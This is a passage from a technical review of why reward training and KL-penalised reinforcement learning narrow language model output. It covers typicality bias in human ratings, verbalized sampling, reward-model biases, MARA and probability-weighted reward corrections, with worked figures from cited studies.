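Without bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so answers of equal merit keep the proportions they had in the base model. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which widens the lead of answers that were already more probable. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3, the power that raised the leading answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.78 in the three-answer example. The strength of the KL penalty, β, matters as much as that of the bias. With the same α, a β of 1 would raise that probability only to 0.53, while a β of 0.02 would raise it above 0.99.

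#### Why the bias mainly decides ties

Suppose a wrong answer is 2.5 times as probable as the right one in the base model, and the right one scores one point higher on true merit. With γ = 3, the bias raises the odds in favour of the wrong answer from 2.5 to about 16. But with β = 0.1, the difference in merit multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. The right answer ends up about 1,400 times as probable as the wrong one.

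If the two answers are equally good jokes, the merit terms cancel, and the joke that was 2.5 times as probable as the other becomes about 16 times as probable. The theory therefore predicts little harm where one answer is clearly best, but severe narrowing in creative writing or simulated conversation, where many answers are about equally good.

The theory also predicts that, among equally good answers, the one the base model rates most probable will remain the most probable, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. This fits a stock pun such as the coffee joke, but it does not explain the name Elias, which is rare in the fiction that OLMo 3 learned from.

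Supervised fine-tuning makes this problem harder. Developers usually fine-tune a model before reward training, so the reference model is the fine-tuned model rather than the base model. If raters still favour what is common in the base model's data, the two probabilities no longer combine into one power:

tuned probability ∝ fine-tuned probability × (base probability)^(α/β) × exp(true merit / β)

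If fine-tuning had made the name Elias too common, typicality bias would push the model back towards ordinary names, so we would need another explanation for why Elias remained so frequent.

### The test on HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to calculate each response's average log-probability per token. They then estimated how well the difference in this average between the responses in a pair predicted which one had the higher helpfulness rating.

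The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If one response is more typical than the other by one standard deviation of these differences, its odds of having the higher rating are 1.42 to 1.47 times what they would be if the two were equally typical. If a response goes from one standard deviation less typical than the other to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of having the higher rating rises by 17 to 19 percentage points, roughly from 41 to 59 percent.

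The researchers also analysed all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and adjusted statistically for the differences. This gave an α of 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM, so the result does not depend on using only matched pairs.

An appendix extends the comparison to four preference datasets and five smaller base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models gave the higher probability to the preferred response in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the researchers don't report matching these pairs for quality. If a base model gives good writing a higher probability than bad writing, the result would be the same with unbiased raters. In addition, the judgments in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4 rather than from people.

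### Equal correctness is not equal merit

Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness and tone, and raters judging helpfulness should consider all three. Clear writing may also be more probable under a base model than muddled writing. The HelpSteer estimate could therefore reflect both a taste for the familiar and a justified preference for better writing, in unknown proportions.

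Typicality and quality are hard to separate, even in an experiment designed to separate them. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to make pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They generated the stories with a small chat model, Zephyr-7B, and measured predictability with the base version of another model.

Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories much less predictable but less coherent. The two researchers read four pairs without knowing which temperature had produced each story. They gave all four ordinary stories 5 out of 5, and the high-temperature stories 2, 3, 4 and 4. The lowest-scoring story had a river on a map, then a statement that the river had not existed for centuries, and then a question about how it could be missing from the map.

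They also read four pairs of ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Across all eight pairs, they judged the more predictable story better in six and more creative in six. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, all because of breaks in logic, while one of the more predictable stories scored that low. The sample is tiny, and the researchers were the only readers. Still, the result shows that a rater can choose the more predictable story because it makes sense, without any bias towards the familiar.

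The correlation Tutone and colleagues found between human ratings and perplexity is ambiguous in the same way. They suggest that readers may find very unpredictable text disjointed.

The derivation holds whether raters like familiar text or familiar text is better written, because in both cases a reward that rises with the base probability sharpens the output. A developer who removed the preference for typical text from the reward would restore variety. This would not lower quality if the preference is pure bias, but it would let in worse writing if typicality is partly a sign of quality.

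### A bias per token or per response

The estimate of α also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole response, while the HelpSteer test used the average log-probability per token. For a response of 200 tokens, the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to less than 0.003 on the total.

With β = 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly would give a γ of 6.7, while the corrected value for a 200-token response gives about 1.03. For a 20-token joke, γ would be about 1.3 if the same α applied. That would make a popular joke more popular, but would not by itself reduce a varied set of jokes to a single one.

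A power as low as 1.03 can still affect long responses, because their total log-probabilities differ by large amounts. Suppose two 200-token responses are equally good, but one has an average log-probability per token that is 0.5 higher. Its reward is then 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.285 higher. Dividing by a β of 0.1 gives 2.85, so training multiplies its odds relative to the other response by exp(2.85), or about 17. The bias could therefore make output noticeably more typical without reducing it to a single response.

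These figures assume that both responses have the same length. When lengths differ, a reward based on the average per token no longer raises the base probability of every response to the same power. The size of the effect also depends on how the developer scales the reward. The HelpSteer test therefore supports the direction of the predicted effect but does not show that the effect is large enough to cause mode collapse.

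### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues use their theory to propose a remedy that needs no further training. They assume that a collapsed model always gives its most probable response to a request. If a user asks for five jokes, for example, that response is a list of five jokes rather than one. The remedy, verbalized sampling, asks for several answers and a probability for each, as in the request that produced five different coffee jokes. A program can then choose among the answers according to those probabilities.

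The researchers prove that a list of distinct answers without probabilities can at best give each answer an equal chance, while a list with probabilities can in principle reproduce the base model's whole distribution. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not that a real model will state them accurately.

The models' stated probabilities were fairly accurate for one simple request. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, and compared the answers with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. Asking for one state at a time gave KL divergences of 0.54 for GPT-4.1 and 0.76 for Claude. Asking for a list without probabilities reduced both to 0.44, and asking for a list with probabilities reduced them to 0.14 and 0.15. RedPajama is a proxy for the models' training data, which their developers have not published.

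The main tests involved poems, stories and jokes. For each prompt, the researchers collected 30 outputs with each method. They measured variety from the similarity of the outputs' embeddings, on a scale where 100 percent is the most varied. The table gives the averages across models.

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
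| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the quality of its outputs 1 to 3 points lower on average. People who compared pairs of outputs also found more variety with verbalized sampling. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 3.01 on average with verbalized sampling and 1.83 when the model was asked for one answer at a time.

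Most of the improvement came from asking for a list, not from asking for probabilities. The plain list accounts for about 60 percent of the gain for stories, two-thirds for poems and almost 90 percent for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o reached 92.8 percent coverage with the plain request and 87.2 percent when it was also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent.

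A list can increase variety because the model generates each item with the earlier ones in its input and can avoid repeating them. This would work whatever had caused the collapse.

#### What the recovered variety says about the cause

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. They measured this on Tülu 3 70B, which has published versions from several stages of training. The base model's diversity score was 22.5 percent. After preference tuning, it was 5.3 percent with ordinary requests and about 15 percent with verbalized sampling. The method restored only about 56 percent of the diversity that tuning had removed, since the 66.8 percent figure includes the diversity that remained after tuning.

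This recovery is good evidence that tuning had not erased the other answers, but much weaker evidence that typicality bias had hidden them. A model narrowed by a small fine-tuning set, or by a reward with no bias towards the familiar, might also give more varied answers when asked for a list. A direct test would be to train two generators on the same human comparisons, remove the typicality term from the reward of one, and compare the variety of their output.

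Output can also become more varied without becoming less typical. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for stories to which it would give a probability below 10 percent, much as one version of verbalized sampling does. These stories were no harder for another model to predict than ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that Zephyr produced melodrama, with apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, which may be easy for a base model to predict. Zephyr is a small model, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from verbalized sampling.

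### Biases that reward models add

Human raters usually influence a generator only through a reward model, which may add biases of its own. If it does, human taste could be a small part of why generators favour the typical.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with five features common in generated text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite responses to contain more of it while keeping the rest of the content similar. They then rewrote those responses without the added feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same kinds of pairs.

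On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with the human choices, meaning that the reward models clearly favoured features that people slightly disliked. Reward models and chat models used as judges differed from the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons. The reward models disagreed with the majority more than 50 percent of the time on vagueness and jargon, but only about 15 percent of the time on list formatting.

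These results show that a reward model can favour something its human raters do not, but not that it favours the typical, because the five features do not measure typicality. Vague general statements may be typical of many kinds of writing, but one jargon example replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis", which is surely less common in ordinary text.

Some of these biases may also have begun with the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model could learn such a tendency and then apply it too strongly. The researchers describe these labels as human, although *Verbalized Sampling* classes the same collection as a mixture of sources.

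Fine-tuning reward models on extra examples that marked the exaggerated features as worse reduced their average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Performance on a standard test of reward models stayed about the same. A developer can therefore reduce some of these biases without replacing the human raters, though disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and flattery.

Tests on single words give more direct evidence of a preference for the common. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They found that the reward models overvalue frequent tokens. Coherence cannot explain this, since every answer is one token long. But frequency was far from the only influence, and one reward model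 gave some of its highest scores to the rare words "felicity" and "sonder" as well as to "love". Reward models usually start from language models that have already learned how common each word is, so the preference may come from those models rather than from human raters.

Other biases differ between reward models, even in direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on mathematics problems with short and long versions of the same correct answer. An older model gave the long versions higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. All five models gave a wrong answer a lower score when it included an expression of doubt. The models also rewarded or penalised text for resembling the style of particular language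 models. A generator trained on such scores could become narrow around whichever style its reward model favoured, whether or not that style was typical.

#### Language models as raters

Developers sometimes use language models in place of human raters, as in UltraFeedback. These models often favour predictable text more strongly than people do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model and human judgments of the same pairs of chatbot responses. Four of the six models for which they could calculate perplexity favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether they had written the response themselves.

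Wataoka and colleagues conclude that language-model judges favour their own output because it is more predictable to them. Later work suggests that predictability explains only part of the effect. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own answers to programming problems when the comparison included only the most predictable answers.

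Tutone and colleagues found that human readers and a model judged stories very differently. The readers gave stories by people an average of 3.03 out of 5 for novelty and stories by models 3.18, a difference that could easily be chance. The model judge gave them 4.20 and 4.90. It also scored less predictable stories lower on all 11 qualities, including originality and novelty. If such a judge were used as the rater, it would reward predictable stories more consistently than these readers did.

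This taste may not come from preference tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through later stages of training, and had each version choose the better of two stories. The OLMo-2 base model already leaned slightly towards the more predictable story, while the Zephyr base model did not. Further training changed this little in either family. They estimate any increase at no more than about 5 percentage points, even for pairs that differed most in predictability. They tested chat models acting as judges, so reward models trained on human comparisons might behave differently.

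The stories the models wrote changed much more. After supervised fine-tuning, the average surprisal per token, measured with an outside model, was about 9 percent lower for OLMo-2's stories and about 25 percent lower for Zephyr's. Preference tuning produced no further drop. By this measure, the stories became more predictable before the models had trained on any preference comparisons, so typicality bias in those comparisons cannot explain the change.

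## The view that maximising any reward narrows output

On this view, reward training narrows output because maximising any reward concentrates probability on whatever scores highest, whether the score comes from people, a reward model, a proof checker or a chemistry simulation. Output could therefore narrow even if raters had no preference for the familiar, or if no human rated anything.

### The target of penalised training

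GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper that later appeared at ICLR 2026, ask what a model would produce if it maximised reward minus the KL penalty perfectly. The answer is the optimum that *Verbalized Sampling* also uses, which they treat as a target distribution:

target probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

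Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

reward = β × log(target probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(tuned model ‖ target)

Z doesn't depend on the tuned model, so training can improve the objective only by bringing the tuned model closer to the target. Reward training with a KL penalty is therefore a way of imitating a distribution that nobody has looked at. The developer specifies that distribution indirectly, by choosing a reward, a reference model and a value of β.

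Z also cancels when we compare two outputs, A and B:

target odds of A to B = reference odds of A to B × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

The table shows the target odds for two answers in two cases. In the first, the reference model gives both answers the same probability, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. In the second, their rewards are equal, but the reference model produces one of them nine times as often as the other.

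| β | Equally likely answers, rewards 1.0 and 0.9 | Reference odds of 9 to 1, equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 9 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 eliminates the lower-scoring answer in practice. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

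When the two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. Suppose the common answer scores 0.9, the rare one scores 1.0, and the reference odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the common answer. The two become equally likely at a β of about 0.046. At 0.1 the common answer is still 3.3 times as likely as the rare one, while at 0.01 the rare one is about 2,400 times as likely as the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested such a prediction in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. They calculated that the preference between two high-scoring outputs would switch at a β of 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

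#### Which outputs survive

A reward with no bias towards the familiar still narrows output, but towards whatever scores highest, which need not be typical. If a hundred answers receive rewards unrelated to how common they are, the most common answer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of scoring highest. With a small β, the model would then usually narrow towards something uncommon, as ChatGPT did when a reward for a "Nerdy" personality spread its use of the word "goblin".

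Among equally rewarded answers, the target keeps the reference model's proportions. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 27 percent of the time and by a rare method 3 percent of the time, and is wrong the other 70 percent. With a reward of 1 for any correct answer and a small β, the target is 90 percent the common method and 10 percent the rare one. This removes the wrong answers but leaves the correct ones as varied as before.

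GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every high-scoring answer to have a high probability. That standard is stricter than keeping the reference model's variety. By the looser standard, equal rewards cause no narrowing among correct answers, at least at the optimum. Among equally good answers, the optimum is more typical than the reference model only if the reward itself favours typical answers, as it would under typicality bias.

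### A guarantee that no output disappears

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the formula for the optimum to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every output some probability, each term in the formula is positive, so the optimum gives every output some probability too. The paper concludes that the generator can't collapse to a single output or a small set of them.

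The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak, because a probability of one in 10⁴³ is also above zero, and no user would ever see an answer that unlikely. Language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so even a severely collapsed model meets this standard before any sampling setting removes the unlikely tokens.

A strong penalty protects variety but limits how much training can improve accuracy. To keep the answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 within odds of 2 to 1, β must be at least 0.144. At that value, training raises the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by a factor of about 1,000, if their rewards are 1 and 0. That is enough when the reference model is often right. But if it is right only once in a thousand attempts, about half of the tuned model's answers will still be wrong. Developers therefore have good reason to choose a smaller β for hard problems,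 which makes the guarantee of variety too weak to be useful.

### When a small majority takes everything

Narrowing by reward is a particular problem when people disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues described this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), before the current debate about verifiable rewards. In their example, 51 percent of raters prefer one of two responses. A perfectly accurate reward model gives that response a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximises reward without a penalty produces it every time. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

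Reward models usually treat the difference between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one response to the other. A 51 to 49 split among raters therefore corresponds to a reward difference of 0.04. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response, the penalised optimum reproduces the 51 percent share when β is 1. The share rises to 60 percent when β is 0.1 and to 98 percent when β is 0.01.

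The reference model can distort the result in the other direction. If β is 1 and the reference model favours the minority's response by 9 to 1, the majority's response ends up with only about 10 percent of the output, even though the reward model is perfectly accurate. Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting points are common. In pairs of responses drawn from Llama-2-7B, the model's relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this, since every extra token lowers a response's probability.

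They judge variety against the distribution of human preferences, rather than against the reference model or an equal share for every good answer. They therefore replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. The optimum then matches the preferences in the reward model exactly. In practice, however, the KL penalty had also kept the text readable. Without it, a small model, OPT-1.3B, produced text with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary reward training.

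A revised version applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's, measured on pairs of responses, by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. But the Llama responses became more than twice as long, and their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the closer match did not bring more variety overall.

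A mixture of the two methods shows what an entropy bonus does to the typical. If developers keep the KL penalty and add an entropy bonus with weight η, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes

tuned probability ∝ (reference probability)^(β / (β + η)) × exp(reward / (β + η))

The power on the reference probability is now below 1, so the bonus flattens the reference model's distribution, whereas typicality bias would sharpen it. If β and η are equal, the power is one half, and reference odds of 9 to 1 between two equally rewarded answers become 3 to 1. The bonus applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) rejects it as a full solution because this makes models less often correct.

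### Reversing the penalty

Many researchers blame narrowing on the direction of the usual KL penalty, KL(tuned ‖ reference), which can stay small even when a model drops outputs. Textbooks call this direction reverse KL and describe it as "mode-seeking", while they describe forward KL, KL(reference ‖ tuned), as "mass-covering".

GX-Chen and colleagues object that this contrast depends on the model being too simple to fit its target. For example, when the model is a single bell curve and the target has two peaks, reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while forward KL stretches it across both. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks, so either direction gives the same result. Language models are flexible, so in their view the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

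Moreover, a forward KL penalty changes the target itself. The optimum becomes

tuned probability = β × reference probability / (Λ − reward)

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Equally rewarded answers have the same denominator, so reference odds of 9 to 1 again stay at 9 to 1. Higher rewards still bring higher probabilities, and a small β still concentrates output on the best answers.

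However, the effect is much milder than under the usual penalty. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the formula gives odds of 2.4 to 1 when β is 0.1, 20 to 1 when it is 0.01, and 200 to 1 when it is 0.001. A user could still find an answer with odds of 1 to 200, but not one with odds of 1 to 10⁴³. Reversing the penalty could therefore reduce narrowing considerably, though it does not eliminate it.

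Some developers may have used the forward KL penalty by accident. GRPO, a widely used training method, draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that it may in practice have estimated the forward KL instead of the reverse.

### Correcting the reward

If the target is at fault, the direct remedy is to choose a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes only the rewards of good answers. The developer sets a threshold for "good". Among the good answers in a batch, the one that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor. Every good answer then receives

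new reward = anchor's reward + β × log(anchor's reference probability / answer's reference probability)

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. If one good answer is nine times as likely as another under the reference model and β is 0.1, the rarer answer receives a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22. This exactly offsets the difference in likelihood, so the two answers become equally likely at the optimum. Good answers with slightly different scores also become equally likely, because they all start from the anchor's reward.

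MARA has the opposite effect to typicality bias. In the formula from *Verbalized Sampling*, MARA in effect sets the bias α to −β for good answers, so the exponent 1 + α/β is zero and the reference probability no longer matters. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* proposes a similar correction, which subtracts a multiple of the base model's log-probability from the rewards of correct answers only.

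#### Experiments on language models

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random. It received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which was more probable under the original model. With MARA, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often, without getting the format wrong more often. This happened with both directions of the KL penalty.

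The ordinary runs collapsed further than the formula for the optimum predicts. Both numbers had the same reward, so their relative odds should not have changed. Unless the original model already gave one number almost every time, something in the training process must have strengthened its initial bias toward one of them.

In a second experiment, on open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model instead of an automatic check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts, then collected ten answers to each of a set of test prompts. A different reward model scored the answers for quality. The researchers also estimated how many of the ten were distinct and how much their embeddings differed. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a related method.

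| Training | Quality | Distinct answers out of ten | Embedding variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with the forward penalty gave the best quality and the most distinct answers, but the standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the smaller differences in that column could be chance. Ordinary reward training hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, but it did reduce embedding variety, which MARA did not restore. The experiment therefore supports MARA as a way to improve quality without losing distinct answers, but it is weak evidence that MARA reverses narrowing.

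#### Experiments on molecules

Molecule generators provide a test of this view without human preferences. A chemical language model writes molecules as strings of characters, as a chat model writes text. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded molecules for predicted binding to a target protein, general resemblance to useful drugs, having fewer than four hydrogen-bond donors, and having a plausible synthesis route. In a harder version of the task, every step of the synthesis had to be an amide coupling, a common reaction in drug-making.

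Each method could score 10,000 molecules. The table shows the average number of different molecules that passed each reward threshold over five runs, for MARA and REINVENT, a standard method in the field. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Task and threshold | REINVENT | MARA |
|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis route, 0.80 | 6,569 ± 186 | 6,834 ± 78 |
| Any synthesis route, 0.85 | 1,614 ± 407 | 1,796 ± 210 |
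| Amide couplings only, 0.80 | 5,433 ± 184 | 5,635 ± 249 |
| Amide couplings only, 0.85 | 1,098 ± 88 | 1,235 ± 130 |

MARA found 4 to 12 percent more molecules, but most of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs. An appendix repeats the comparison with two other reward weights, and MARA found more molecules in only five of those eight tests. It did not increase variety in the molecules' broader structure, which the researchers had not designed it to do. REINVENT was also far from collapse and found thousands of different acceptable molecules. The mathematics applies whatever the source of the reward, but these results don't show a severe loss of variety that MARA could repair.

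### Training without a penalty

Some reward training has no KL penalty at all, and the formula for the penalised optimum doesn't apply to it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examined how probabilities change during such training. They assumed that the model has a separate adjustable score for each possible answer and that training follows the exact slope of the average reward. They proved that, for any two answers A and B,

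rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A × advantage of A − p_B × advantage of B

Here p_A and p_B are the current probabilities, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Each advantage is weighted by the answer's probability, because the model learns more often from answers it gives more often. If two correct answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one increases its lead over the other, and its larger share then increases that lead further.

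The two solution methods with shares of 27 and 3 percent show how strong this effect can be. In this example, the wrong answers count as a single output with the other 70 percent, and the reward is 1 for either correct method and 0 for a wrong answer. The odds between the correct methods start at 9 to 1. According to the equation, they reach about 37 to 1 when wrong answers have fallen to 10 percent, and about 120 to 1 when wrong answers have fallen to 1 percent. The optimum under the KL penalty would have kept them at 9 to 1.

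Unpenalised training can therefore make output more typical even when the reward is unbiased, an exception to the rule that such pressure must come from the reward. The size of the effect depends on the initial lead. If the two methods start at 16 and 14 percent, the odds between them rise only from 1.1 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1 by the time wrong answers fall to 1 percent. The advantage of a correct answer also shrinks as the model improves, so the process slows.

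Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that collapse is inevitable, whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty a developer adds. Their equation does not support this, because either addition changes the objective and adds a term that counteracts the collapse. They also write that the initial values determine which answer dominates, but with only two answers, the equation always moves probability towards the one with the higher reward, even if it starts out rare. The move is slow while that answer is rare. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, it is about 90 times slower when the better answer has a share of 0.1 percent than when it has 10 percent. A developer who stops training early could therefore end up with the common answer.

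#### How chance breaks ties

Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, two answers with the same reward and the same probability stay equally probable. But real training uses a limited number of samples, so one answer will usually appear more often than the other by chance. Training then reinforces that answer more, which makes it more likely to appear in the next batch.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation with three correct answers. Even when all three started with equal probability, GRPO collapsed to one of them. When one answer had a head start, the collapse was faster and its result more predictable. The total probability of being correct stayed high throughout, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse.

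The loss was also hard to reverse, because an answer can't earn a reward unless the model samples it, and the model seldom samples rare answers. If the model samples answers in groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 1 percent is missing from about 92 percent of the groups.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes the same process with an equation from population genetics. In a small population, a gene variant with no advantage can spread to everyone because its carriers happened to have more offspring. GRPO likewise favours no correct answer over another, so random differences between batches shift their probabilities until one answer or a small group of them dominates. Larger batches reduce the noise and slow the process.

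In the simplest version of the genetic model, a variant's chance of taking over equals its initial share. If this held for training, a common answer that started with odds of 9 to 1 over a rare one would take over in about nine runs out of ten, and the rare answer would take over in the rest. The average over many runs would still be 9 to 1, but each model would give only one answer. This is narrowing through variance, which Skobelev and colleagues also found in models trained to imitate small samples. The same pattern fits the experiment with random numbers, in which most, but not all, of the collapsed runs settled on the number the original model preferred.

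#### Rewarding rare answers more

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, which they estimate from its frequency in the group. This removes the extra weight on common answers. Under exact training, each answer's final probability is then proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would end up with probabilities of about 53 and 47 percent.

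In one demonstration, a program moved across a grid towards two goals with the same reward. There were 35 paths to goal A and 7 to goal B. When trained with GRPO, the program reached both goals early in training but later went to A almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. With the correction, it continued to reach both goals about equally often.

The researchers also tested the correction on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions each. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, with a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for any valid solution, then measured the share of all valid solutions it found over repeated attempts. FlowRL, shown in the table, is an earlier method that also aims to match output to rewards.

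| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with corrected rewards | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are much larger improvements than MARA achieved in chat. They show that ordinary GRPO leaves out many solutions the same model could learn to give. The comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't show how many solutions the model would have found before training.

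The correction depends on a good estimate of each answer's frequency. On the causal puzzles, the model found only 17.6 percent of the solutions with groups of four samples, and results with larger groups varied with the settings. Frequency would be even harder to estimate for stories and essays, because almost every text is unique and someone would have to decide which ones count as the same answer. Making probability proportional to reward also leaves little probability for the best answer when there are many mediocre ones. If one answer scores 1 and a hundred others score 0.1 each, the best one gets only about 9 percent.

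Sinha and colleagues also trained a molecule generator, but they used a different protein and combined the scores differently than GX-Chen and colleagues did. At the 0.85 threshold, with any synthesis route allowed, the corrected method found 1,580 different molecules and REINVENT found 418. With only amide couplings allowed and a threshold of 0.80, the counts were 1,478 and 1. Finding only one molecule means REINVENT failed to learn the task, so greater variety probably doesn't explain all of that second difference.

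### The case for other divergences

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL penalty is not the main problem, but other researchers have reduced narrowing by changing it. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025, also at ICLR 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, with a reward for correct results. They tested it on Bird, the dataset used for training, and on another dataset, Spider. For each, they measured how often the model's most likely answer was correct, and how often at least one of 16 attempts was. A model that repeats the same mistake gains little from extra attempts, so the second figure indirectly measures variety.

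| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the last row treats the two models symmetrically by comparing each with their average. On Bird, the direction of the penalty made almost no difference to the results with 16 attempts. On Spider, the score was 5 points higher with forward KL than with reverse KL. The gap was wider on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. The average score on these problems with repeated attempts was 60.4 for the starting model, 48.5 after training with reverse KL and 61.0 with forward KL.

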